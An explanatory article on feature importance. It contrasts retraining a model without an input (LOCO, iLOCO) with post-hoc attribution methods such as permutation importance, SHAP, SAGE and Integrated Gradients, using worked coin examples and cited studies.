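# Retraining without an input versus post-hoc attribution: two ways to find what a model depends on

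## What does it mean for a model to depend on an input?

Feature importance is the study of how much a machine-learning model depends on each of its inputs. Researchers measure this dependence in two main ways. They can retrain the model without an input and see how much worse the new model predicts. Or they can use post-hoc attribution, which scores each input on the finished model without retraining it, for example by scrambling that input's values and recording how the predictions change. Analysts use both approaches to audit models that inform loan and parole decisions, to find out which measurements are worth paying for, and to look for scientific hypotheses in data. The two approaches often give different answers on the same data, largely because "depends on" has several meanings.

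### Models, features, loss and training

A trained model is a fixed function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction. The parts of the description, such as columns in a table, pixels in an image or words in a text, are called features. A training example is one case with its features and its known outcome, usually one row of a table. A loss compares a prediction with the true outcome and returns a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. Squared error is a common loss.

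Training is the procedure that turns data into a model. In *Model Class Reliance*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) distinguish the procedure from the model, and much of what follows relies on this distinction. Deleting a column from the data makes the same procedure return a different function. Deleting a row does too, and researchers use this to study dependence on training examples.

Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, use 731 days of data to predict bicycle rentals from 12 features, such as temperature, season, wind speed and day of the week. Their random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, explains 90% of the variation in rentals on test data. They score the features by permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values in the fixed model, and by leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO),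 which retrains the model without the feature. Both methods put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of data collection in the top six, but in a different order. An analyst who wants to know what matters most for bicycle rentals has no obvious reason to prefer either ranking.

### Three meanings of dependence

The question may be about one particular trained model. Fitted-model reliance is how much that model's outputs or accuracy depend on an input. An auditor checking whether a bank's scoring model responds to an applicant's age needs to measure this, and other models the bank could have trained are irrelevant.

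The question may instead be how much the training procedure relies on the input. To answer it, the analyst trains a full model on all the inputs, then trains a reduced model the same way with one input or group of inputs removed. The difference between the two models is the retraining counterfactual. Fisher and colleagues call this "algorithm reliance" because the models have only their training procedure in common, so comparing them cannot measure how much either one relies on the input.

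The question may also be about the world that the data came from. Population importance is how much an input helps the best possible predictor under the true distribution of the data, so it doesn't depend on any trained model. Importance in this sense can still mean different things. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers, who may want to know which of them are associated with a disease at all, whether a given one is still necessary when all the others are available, or whether some smaller set could replace it. A biomarker can be strongly associated with the disease and still be unnecessary. An input can also be necessary without being associated with the outcome on its own. If the outcome is whether two fair coin tosses differ, each toss alone carries no information about it, but the two together determine it.

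If the full and reduced models both approach the best possible predictors, the loss from retraining without a feature approaches that feature's population importance, given all the others. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, attribute the gap between the two quantities to the limits of the training procedure and the finite training sample.

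A limited training procedure may never recover an input's population importance, however much data it has. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, construct a case with a column *x*, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a second column holding *x*², which equals the outcome. The second column adds no information to the first, because it can be computed from *x*. But a procedure that fits only linear functions predicts perfectly with the *x*² column and can do no better than guess the average without it. Retraining without that column therefore shows a large loss, even though its population importance, given *x*, is zero.

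### Two identical columns

The three meanings differ most clearly when a data set contains two copies, A and B, of the same useful column. In this example, the outcome equals the number that both copies hold. Raskutti and colleagues work through several versions of this case.

Many different models now predict perfectly. One returns A, another returns B, and a third returns their average. A and B are equal on every row of the data, so no row can be used to tell these models apart. But they are different functions, because for an artificial case with A = 2 and B = 0, they return 2, 0 and 1 respectively.

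Suppose training happened to produce the model that returns A. This fitted model relies entirely on A and not at all on B. If we delete A and retrain, the new model uses B instead and the error stays at zero. The error also stays at zero if we delete only B. If we delete both, the retrained model can only guess the average, so the error rises sharply. In the population, A alone is enough to predict the outcome, but it adds nothing once B is known.

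Each of these answers is correct but easy to misread. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, note that the retraining score of zero correctly shows that the column can be dropped, but that a reader could easily take it to mean the column plays no part in the prediction. Someone who finds that a model relies entirely on A could just as easily conclude, wrongly, that A is indispensable.

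A model can also respond to columns that carry no information about the outcome. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, Ewald and colleagues included two such columns that were nearly identical. Their linear model predicted almost perfectly but contained the term 0.36*x*₁ − 0.36*x*₂. The two parts of this term nearly cancel on real rows. Shuffling one column stops them from cancelling, so the predictions get worse and permutation importance is positive, whereas retraining correctly assigned the pair no importance.

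Exact duplicates are rare in practice, but several models often predict about equally well while using the inputs differently. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (2026), for example, compares several kinds of model trained to predict the results of electrospinning, a process that makes very fine fibres with a high voltage. The same feature ranked first in all of them, but the average correlation between pairs of models over the full ranking was only 0.584, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

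This matters for audits in which auditors lack access to the real system and instead train and explain a stand-in. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated such an audit of Amazon's product rankings. The stand-ins had test accuracies between 0.69 and 0.72, and the important features changed with the choice of stand-in. Retraining does not solve this problem. It can show that a good model exists without a given feature, but as Fisher and colleagues point out, it puts no limit on how much another good model might rely on that feature. They therefore examined a whole class of models, using criminal records from Broward County, Florida. Among linear classifiers that predicted reoffending well from criminal history, age, race and sex, none relied heavily on race and sex, which is a stronger finding than a low score for any single model.

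### One prediction or all of them

Global importance describes a feature's role across the population, while local importance describes its role in one prediction. A feature can matter globally but be irrelevant to a particular person's prediction. For example, if a model raises its risk estimate only when blood pressure exceeds some threshold, small changes in blood pressure make no difference for a patient far below it. However, a feature that never affects the model's output is irrelevant to every individual prediction.

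Averages can also hide local effects. A treatment that helps one group and harms another by the same amount may have an average effect of zero, although it affects everyone who takes it.

Two local explanations of the same prediction can differ in sign. Rawal and colleagues examined a model that gave a 30-year-old patient a 0.235 probability of diabetes. SHAP, a popular post-hoc method, gave the patient's age a positive score, meaning that it raised the prediction, while their own method gave it a negative score. SHAP measures how the model's output changes when the age value changes, whereas their method measures how much knowing the patient's age should shift a guess about that output.

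### Prediction and causation

None of this shows what would happen if someone changed the feature in the real world. Verdinelli and Wasserman treat that as a separate, causal kind of importance. Their example is how an outcome would have differed if Mary had been five years younger.

Suppose a drug's dose determines its level in the blood, and the blood level alone determines the patient's response. Changing the dose changes the response, but a model that already has the blood level predicts just as well when retrained without the dose. Conversely, a barometer reading helps predict rain, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Raskutti and colleagues show that if experimenters assign a feature's values at random, the feature has no causal effect exactly when the outcome is statistically independent of it. But most data sets used to compute importance scores are observational, and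 inferring cause from prediction in them requires assumptions that no importance score can provide.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should describe the model or the world the model learned from. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named this dispute in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, and the name is still used. For instance, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same two labels when comparing explanations of models trained on US census data.

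The dispute arose over Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. To compute them, an analyst must decide what to feed the model when some features are treated as unknown. The "interventional" option fills the gaps with values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features. The "observational" option fills them with values that fit the known features. "Interventional" here refers to changing the model's inputs, not the world. Both options keep the trained model fixed.

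The case for explaining the model itself starts with an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan and who wants to know what would change the output of that bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score, and set as many as ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking. That result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model of this kind the interventional score is the change in the output (on the log-odds scale) from setting a feature to its average.

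The better argument is that a feature the model does not use should get no credit, a rule that observational scores break. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 participants in a US health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but the observational scores still gave it some credit because it correlates with features that were. Someone who acted on such a score would be changing a number that the model does not use. But the misplaced credit can be informative. If a lender deletes a protected attribute but keeps close proxies for it, an observational score can reveal this, although an ordinary check of correlations might do so too.

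A biologist may want to learn about the data rather than the model. Many models would fit the measurements equally well, and which one training produces is partly an accident. Chen and colleagues took gene-expression data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they also credited genes that the lasso had dropped.

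Supporters of this side also object that interventional scores depend on impossible cases, such as a person with a very large waist and a very low body mass index. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's output there could be anything. Rawal and colleagues supported the objection with diabetes data that they had altered so that age was uncorrelated with the disease. SHAP and LIME, another common post-hoc method, still gave age some importance, which they count as an error. It is an error if the aim is to learn about diabetes, but it may be an accurate description of the model. The model may well use age, since the two coins show that a feature can be uninformative alone and useful in combination. Confusing the two aims has practical consequences. Of 1,151 articles on explainable AI and science that Rawal and colleagues analysed, 4.9% used explanations to propose new hypotheses,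 and 70% of those relied on SHAP.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the application, unless the features are independent, in which case the two scores are equal. Their gene experiment also suggests an alternative, which is to change the training instead of the explanation. When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear method that spreads weight over correlated genes, interventional scores did about as well as observational scores had done on the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the observational scores took six hours.

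The data side is more closely linked to retraining. Ewald and colleagues explain that if the full model is the best possible predictor under squared error, averaging its output over plausible values of a missing feature gives the same predictions as the best model without that feature. An observational score can therefore be seen as a way to estimate the result of retraining without doing it. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how good the model is and how well the analyst can estimate which values are plausible.

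Each approach's score measures the effect of one particular change. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for computing many such scores, cautions against treating them as general measures of statistical dependence. The table lists the change each approach makes.

| Approach | What it holds fixed | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the feature | The training procedure, the rows and the other columns | The set of features, and with it the trained model |
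| Post-hoc, with new values drawn regardless of the other features | The trained model and the other features' values | The feature's values and their link to the other features |
| Post-hoc, with new values drawn to fit the other features | The trained model and the links among features | The feature's values, within the range that the other features make plausible |
| Post-hoc, with gradients | The trained model | One input, by a very small amount |

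## What does retraining without a feature measure?

The standard way to score a feature by retraining is leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature). The score is the rise in prediction error when the training procedure has to manage without the feature. The steps are:

1. Set aside some rows as test data and train the full model on the rest.
2. Measure the full model's average loss on the test rows.
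3. Delete the feature's column everywhere and train a reduced model on the remaining columns with the same procedure.
4. Measure the reduced model's average loss on the same test rows.
5. Subtract the full model's loss from the reduced model's loss.

Scoring every feature takes one extra training run per feature. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, a book chapter that covers the method under another name, applies it to a random forest that predicts bicycle rentals. Temperature and the previous number of rentals scored highest. The holiday feature had a negative score, so the forest predicted better when retrained without that feature.

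### The population quantity

A score from one data set is an estimate. To define what it estimates, let *Y* be the outcome and μ(*X*) the best possible prediction from all the features under squared error, which is the average outcome among cases with those feature values. Let μ₋ⱼ(*X*) be the best possible prediction without feature *j*. The population LOCO score is

E[(*Y* − μ₋ⱼ(*X*))²] − E[(*Y* − μ(*X*))²],

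where E means the average over the population. Verdinelli and Wasserman list three other ways to write it.

Removing feature *j* raises the expected squared error by E[(μ(*X*) − μ₋ⱼ(*X*))²], the average squared gap between the full and reduced models' predictions. The reduced model's error is the full model's error plus the gap between the predictions, so its square is the full model's squared error plus the squared gap plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the best predictor's errors average to zero at every combination of feature values. Subtracting the full model's average squared error therefore leaves the average squared gap.

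The score also equals the drop in *R*², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain, multiplied by the variance of *Y*. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) therefore describes LOCO as a version of *R*² that assumes no particular form of model. The score also equals the upper Sobol index, which is used to study how a function's output varies with its inputs. The index is the variance that remains in μ(*X*) once all the other features are known, averaged over their values.

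For example, suppose that three fair coins *A*, *B* and *C* each count as +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The outcome is 2*A* + *B* + *C*, and the model sees only *A* and *B*. The best prediction is 2*A* + *B*, with a squared error of 1. Without *A*, the best prediction is *B* and the average squared error is 5, so the LOCO score of *A* is 4. The two predictions differ by 2*A*, whose square is always 4. *R*² falls from 5/6 to 1/6, and multiplying this drop by the outcome's variance of 6 also gives 4. If *B* is known, the variance left in 2*A* + *B* is again 4.

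These equalities hold for the best possible predictors but can fail for real models. Two random forests trained with different random seeds make slightly different predictions, so the squared gap is positive even for a useless feature. The difference in losses for the same feature could be zero or negative.

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, extend the definition to almost any measure of how well a model predicts, including accuracy and AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In one of their simulations, two independent features with weights of 2.5 and 3.5 determine the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Removing the first lowers the best predictor's accuracy by 0.136 and its AUC by 0.105, while removing the second lowers them by 0.236 and 0.221. The second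 feature is thus 1.7 times as important as the first by accuracy and 2.1 times by AUC, so "twice as important" means little unless the measure is specified.

### From regression terms to any model

Long before the name leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) existed, statisticians judged a term in a regression by how much *R*², or a similar measure of fit, fell when they dropped it. In a linear model, the population LOCO score is the feature's squared coefficient multiplied by the variance of the part of the feature that the other features cannot predict. Correlation among features changes the score because it changes this variance.

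Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, introduced LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) for analysts who assume that their model is wrong. A wrong model's coefficients are hard to interpret, and many models have none, but an analyst can check any model's predictions. Lei and colleagues trained one model with the feature and one without it on half of the data, then compared their absolute errors on each case in the other half. In one simulation with 200 observations and 500 features, only five features affected the outcome. A lasso kept those five and 12 irrelevant ones. When they retrained without each of the 17 in turn, the median rise in error was well above zero for the five relevant features and close to zero for the other 12.

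Comparing errors case by case can also show which cases a feature matters for. In another simulation, one feature affected the outcome only when its value was negative, and removing it clearly raised the error only for those cases.

Retraining repeats every step of the procedure, including any feature selection. The reduced model may therefore select quite different features from the full one, as Rinaldo, Wasserman and G'Sell (2016) point out in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*.

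Lei and colleagues' score describes the two models trained on one particular half of the data. Williamson and colleagues instead estimate the population quantity, because a feature with great predictive value may play only a small part in a given algorithm. They use the trained models only to estimate the best predictors, and recommend flexible models, such as a weighted combination of boosted trees, random forests and regressions, because a rigid model can bias the estimate. A third target, which *xplainfi* calls learner importance, lies between these two. It is the importance of a feature to a training procedure across many possible training samples, and estimating it usually means repeating the whole comparison on resampled data.

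### Groups and single features

An analyst can measure the joint importance of several columns by deleting them all and retraining, which is useful when features overlap. In the LOFO chapter's bicycle example, adding an exact copy of the temperature column made the scores of both columns fall almost to zero, as happened with columns A and B. Removing both together would have restored temperature's high score. Williamson and colleagues advise using scientific knowledge to decide which features to group.

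The opposite approach is to train on one feature alone and measure the improvement over a constant prediction. Ewald and colleagues call this leave-one-covariate-in. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) treats it and LOCO as two cases of comparing a set of features with a smaller subset.

A feature can have a single-feature score of zero and still have a high LOCO score. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which the outcome is the product *ZW* plus noise, where *Z* and *W* are independent with mean zero and variance one. A third feature, *Q*, is a noisy stand-in for *Z*. As in the earlier example of two coin tosses, no feature is useful on its own, so all three single-feature scores are zero. If the correlation between *Z* and *Q* is 0.8, the LOCO scores are 0.36 for *Z*, 1 for *W* and 0 for *Q*. *W* scores higher than *Z* only because *Q* can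 partly replace *Z*.

*xplainfi* describes single-feature models as rarely useful, because simpler statistics can measure the association between two variables. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen see a use for them in judging a cheap measurement that might have to be a model's only input.

Many practical questions are about adding features to a starting set. Williamson and colleagues used 611 versions of HIV to study which features of the virus's outer protein predict whether an antibody neutralises it. They compared models that used only the patient's geographic region with models that also used one of 13 groups of protein features. The top five groups included the sites where the virus binds to human cells, which agrees with laboratory experiments.

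*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) criticises LOCO for testing each feature only against all the others, which misses value that features hold jointly. Shapley values address this by averaging a feature's contribution over all subsets of the others. Verdinelli and Wasserman reply that most of those subsets make poor models, so a feature's performance in them matters little. Their reply is convincing when the analyst has all the features and is deciding whether to keep one. If several features may be standing in for one another, removing them as a group tests this directly.

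### Pairs of features

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, extend LOCO to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. They train a full model, a model without feature *j*, a model without feature *k* and a model without either. If Δ stands for the rise in error from each removal, the score is

iLOCO = Δⱼ + Δₖ − Δⱼₖ.

If the features contribute separately, the two single losses add up to the joint loss and the score is zero. If they work only in combination, removing either one removes the whole benefit, so the single losses count it twice and the score is positive. If they are substitutes, removing one lowers performance only a little but removing both lowers it a lot, so the score is negative. Little and colleagues therefore read a positive score as a sign of interaction and a strongly negative one as a sign of two important but correlated features.

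That interpretation is reliable only when the features are independent or nearly interchangeable. The table shows five cases with two fair coins, again coded as +1 and −1. All five use squared error and the best possible predictors.

| Outcome | Loss without *A* | Loss without *B* | Loss without both | iLOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* + *B*, independent coins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *A* × *B*, independent coins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
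| *A*, with *B* always equal to *A* | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| *A* + *B*, coins that differ three times in four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *A* + *B* + *A* × *B*, coins that agree two times in three | 1.78 | 1.78 | 3.56 | 0 |

In the fourth case, the score is positive although the coins do not interact. In the fifth, they do interact, but their overlap exactly cancels the interaction's effect on the score. The argument that iLOCO isolates interactions assumes that the prediction function splits into uncorrelated parts, and that assumption is false in both cases.

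A pair of features can also get a positive score from an interaction that includes other features. If the outcome is the product of three independent coins, each of the three pairs scores 1. This may explain a result that Little and colleagues treat as a weakness of one of their estimates. They simulated a three-way interaction and counted how often one particular pair of its features scored highest of all pairs, expecting this almost never to happen. With separate training and test data, it happened about a quarter of the time, which they attribute to instability from splitting a small data set. But if the three pairs were tied, each would come first about a third of the time.

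They also predicted the ratings of 15,972 cocktails from 200 common ingredients. The pair of triple sec and agave syrup had a clearly positive score, as did coffee liqueur and espresso. The 200 ingredients form 19,900 pairs, too many to retrain for each one, so they trained many small models on random subsets of rows and columns. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) also uses this method, for single features.

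### Zero and negative scores

A population score of zero means that the best predictor does no worse without the feature, as long as it keeps all the others. Two features that each score zero may not both be safe to delete, as the copied temperature column shows. The LOFO chapter advises removing one feature and recomputing all the scores before considering another. A feature that scores zero may also be worth keeping. In the chapter's model of penguins' sex, species looked removable, but the author would keep it because body measurements have to be compared within a species.

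The meaning of a zero score also depends on the loss. Ewald and colleagues describe a feature that changes how widely the outcome varies but not its average. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average, so the feature scores zero even though it carries information about the outcome. Accuracy can also miss information. If a feature moves a patient's risk between 60% and 90%, the best yes-or-no prediction is "yes" either way, and removing the feature doesn't reduce accuracy. Ewald and colleagues show that under cross-entropy, which scores the predicted probabilities, a zero score from the best possible predictors means that the feature adds no information to the others.

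A positive score is easier to interpret, but interpreting it also requires good models. Ewald and colleagues conclude from their bicycle data that six features, including wind speed and day of the week, carry information about rentals that the other features lack. This conclusion assumes their forests were close to the best possible predictors. The example of *x* and *x*² shows that a limited procedure can produce a large score for a feature that adds no information.

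The population score is never negative, because the best predictor can ignore a feature that does not help. Trained models can have negative scores, although Little and colleagues write that LOCO scores must be non-negative by definition. Training with a useless column can produce a worse model than training without it, and the reduced model can also look better on a particular test set by chance. The LOFO chapter recommends removing features with negative scores, which is reasonable if the score is clearly below zero. But a small negative score may be noise, since two identical temperature columns in the same chapter received slightly different scores purely because of randomness in training. For procedures with random elements, *xplainfi* recommends retraining several times and averaging.

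### The reduced model is a different model

The main objection to LOCO is that it trains a second model to explain the first. Deleting a column can make a decision-tree procedure grow a completely different tree, and the LOFO chapter advises against using the method for audits. Suppose a bank's model relies heavily on age, and a model retrained without age predicts just as well from years of employment. Age then has a LOCO score of zero, even if the original model refused applicants because of their age.

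Defenders of LOCO usually reply that it is meant to describe the training procedure, or the data if the procedure is good enough, rather than one fitted model. If the bank is deciding whether to stop asking for applicants' ages, it would have to train a new model anyway, so it needs to know that model's accuracy. This justifies using LOCO for such decisions, but it also means accepting that LOCO cannot measure how much a fitted model relies on a feature.

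*LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) departs from this division by presenting LOCO as a measure of how important a feature is to a specific trained model, since the score compares that model with a version retrained without the feature. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the score measures how much more accurate the model is than the retrained version, not how much the model relies on the feature.

The analyst partly controls how closely the reduced model resembles the original. Most procedures have hyperparameters, settings that the analyst fixes before training, such as the strength of a lasso's penalty. Lei and colleagues chose a new penalty for each reduced model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen chose settings once, with all the features, and reused them to save computation, but warned that these settings might not suit the reduced models. If they don't, the reduced model does worse than it could have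 and the feature's score is too high. According to the LOFO chapter, reusing the settings keeps the comparison closer to the original model, while choosing new ones reveals more about the data. The chapter also suggests retraining with the feature's column shuffled rather than deleted, so that both models have the same number of features, although shuffling adds randomness.

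## How do post-hoc methods score an input without retraining?

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so an analyst cannot delete a column and run the model again. Most post-hoc methods instead replace the column's values and compare the model's behaviour before and after. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 published methods work by removing features. They differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they turn the results into a score.

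LOCO also fits this framework; it removes a feature by retraining the model without it. Permutation importance and conditional permutation importance differ from LOCO only in how they remove the feature, so any disagreement with LOCO beyond sampling error comes from that difference.

The two identical columns from earlier show what each method computes. Let *A* be a fair coin flip, coded +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let *B* be an exact copy. The outcome equals *A*, and the trained model returns *A*. As before, LOCO scores both columns zero.

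### Replacing one input at a time

Mean replacement sets a feature to its average. For one case, the score is the change in the prediction. For a whole data set, it is usually the rise in loss:

E[L(*Y*, *f*(*x̄*ⱼ, *X*₋ⱼ))] − E[L(*Y*, *f*(*X*))],

where *f* is the fixed model, L is the loss, *x̄*ⱼ is the average of feature *j* and *X*₋ⱼ stands for all the other features. With *n* cases and *p* features, this takes *n* predictions on the original data and another *n* for each feature.

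In the coin example, the average of *A* is 0, so replacing *A* with its average makes the model predict 0 every time and raises its squared error from 0 to 1. Replacing *B* the same way changes nothing. But no coin has the value 0, and the average of a real yes-or-no column is likewise a value that no row can have, so the model may behave oddly when given one.

Permutation importance uses values that do occur in the data:

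1. Measure the fixed model's average loss on test data.
2. Shuffle feature *j*'s column across the rows and leave the other columns alone.
3. Measure the loss again and subtract the original loss.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

Shuffling uses the same formula as mean replacement, with the shuffled value *X̃*ⱼ in place of *x̄*ⱼ. Ten shuffles of each of 12 features on 1,000 rows require 121,000 predictions but no new model. Shuffling *A* gives about half the rows the wrong sign, and each of those rows has a squared error of 4, so the score is 2. This is twice the score from mean replacement, because a wrong value causes a larger error than a neutral one. *B* again scores 0.

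Conditional permutation importance draws the new value from the distribution of feature *j* among cases with the same other features. Since *A* can be inferred exactly from *B*, every new value of *A* equals the old one and the score is 0, as it is under LOCO. The number of predictions is the same as before, but the analyst also has to estimate the conditional distribution. The simplest option in *xplainfi* assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, while others fit decision trees or random forests to the features. Conditional permutation importance avoids retraining the model being explained, but it may require training another model for each feature.

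An analyst can also make the new values fit only some of the other features, which *xplainfi* calls relative feature importance. Fitting them to none of the other features gives ordinary permutation importance, and fitting them to all the others gives the conditional version.

### Averaging over subsets of inputs

A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all subsets of the others. The idea comes from the theory of how players in a game should share their winnings. The analyst first defines a value *v*(*S*), which describes what the model does when it knows only the features in a subset *S*. The score of feature *j* is then

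φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum covers every subset *S* that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The weights have a simple interpretation. If the analyst reveals the features one by one in random order, φⱼ is the average change in *v* at the moment when feature *j* appears.

SHAP applies this to a single prediction. To compute *v*(*S*), the analyst keeps the case's own values for the features in *S*, fills in the rest many times, and averages the model's outputs. The fill-in values can come from the marginal distribution (the "interventional" option described earlier) or the conditional distribution (the "observational" option).

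When both coins show heads, the model outputs 1. Its average output is 0, so the two scores must add up to 1. With marginal filling, revealing *A* always raises the value from 0 to 1 and revealing *B* never changes it, so the scores are 1 and 0. With conditional filling, revealing either coin also reveals the other, so the first coin revealed gets credit for the whole increase. Each coin comes first half the time, so both score ½.

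Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional filling is consistent with the standard rules of probability, although here it assigns importance to *B*, which the model does not use.

Supporters of Shapley values often cite a theorem that no other way of sharing credit has certain desirable properties. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that the theorem still allows more than one explanation, because different definitions of *v* give very different scores. They propose Baseline Shapley, which replaces each missing input with its value from one fixed reference case.

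The number of subsets doubles with each added feature. With 12 features there are 4,096, and with 30 there are more than a billion. Computing *v*(*S*) for each subset also takes many predictions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, describe the usual shortcuts. One is to sample subsets at random and average the changes, which gives the right answer on average. Another, KernelSHAP, estimates all the scores together with a regression. They also point out that an analyst could in theory compute *v*(*S*) by retraining the model on each subset. Shapley values therefore summarise removals, and they are post-hoc only when the analyst fills in the missing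 features instead of retraining.

SAGE uses the same weighted average to divide up a model's performance on a whole data set. Here *v*(*S*) is the drop in loss, compared with a constant prediction, when the model knows only the features in *S*:

*v*(*S*) = E[L(*Y*, constant)] − E[L(*Y*, *f*ₛ(*X*ₛ))],

where *f*ₛ is the model's output averaged over fill-in values for the other features. As with SHAP, those values can come from the marginal or the conditional distribution. The scores add up to the model's total improvement over the constant prediction. *xplainfi* estimates them by adding features in random orders. For 12 features and 100 orders it evaluates 1,201 subsets. With 1,000 rows and 100 fill-in values per row, that comes to about 120 million predictions.

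SHAP and SAGE can score a feature differently because SHAP measures its effect on predictions and SAGE measures its effect on loss. Suppose a model predicts *A* + ½*C*, where *C* is another fair coin, unrelated to the outcome *A*. *C* moves every prediction by ½, so its SHAP score is always +½ or −½. Its SAGE score is −¼, because using *C* makes the predictions worse. Its permutation importance is 0, because a shuffled *C* adds as much error as the original. An analyst who looked only at permutation importance could wrongly conclude that the model does not use *C*.

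### Following the gradient

Gradient methods score features without removing them. A plain gradient, ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ, is the rate at which the output changes when feature *j* changes by a tiny amount. One forward and one backward pass through a neural network give the gradients for all features at once, so this takes little compute even for an image with a million pixels. It works only if the output changes smoothly with the inputs. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

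A gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At a value of 4, the gradient is 0, even though changing the value to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference case *x*′ to the actual case *x*:

IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα.

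In practice, the analyst computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line, averages the gradients, and multiplies the result by the distance the feature moved. In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 4 is ¼ and the distance is 4, so the score is 1. The scores of all the features add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual case and the reference case.

The scores depend on the choice of reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists all zeros, the average case, a random training example and a blurred image among the common options. A feature that equals its reference value always scores zero, so if the reference is a black image, black pixels score zero even when the model uses them to recognise a black cat.

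Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley can divide credit differently even with the same reference. For the output *x*₁ × *x*₂², with an actual case of (1, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), Baseline Shapley gives each feature ½, while Integrated Gradients gives *x*₁ ⅓ and *x*₂ ⅔.

The table compares the scores for the model that returns *A*. The SHAP and gradient scores are for a case where both coins show heads, and Integrated Gradients uses 0 as the reference value for each coin.

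| Method | Score of *A* | Score of *B* | Cost with *n* cases and *p* features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0 | 0 | *p* extra training runs |
| Mean replacement | 1 | 0 | *n*(1 + *p*) predictions |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 | *n*(1 + *p* × shuffles) predictions |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0 | 0 | The same, plus learning the conditional distributions |
| SHAP, marginal | 1 | 0 | 2ᵖ × fill-ins per case if exact |
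| SHAP, conditional | ½ | ½ | The same, plus learning the conditional distributions |
| SAGE, marginal | 1 | 0 | *n* × fill-ins × (1 + *p* × orders) |
| SAGE, conditional | ½ | ½ | The same, plus learning the conditional distributions |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 | One gradient per case |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | One gradient per point on the line, per case |

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

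SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear, which their supporters consider strengths. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Linear means that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that if the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at revealing how the model behaves. The result applies to practical tasks such as working out how the output responds to small changes in a feature, or what a refused loan applicant should change.

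A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature takes the values 1 to 5 equally often, and consider two models whose outputs follow straight lines between these points:

| Feature value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first model | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Output of the second model | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For a person with the value 3, both models predict 4. Their average output is 2, so both get a SHAP score of 2. Integrated Gradients with a reference value of 1 gives both a score of 4. But increasing the value from 3 to 4 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Completeness fixes the score regardless of how the model's output changes near the person's value. Because of linearity, the same problem occurs in models that add up the effects of many features.

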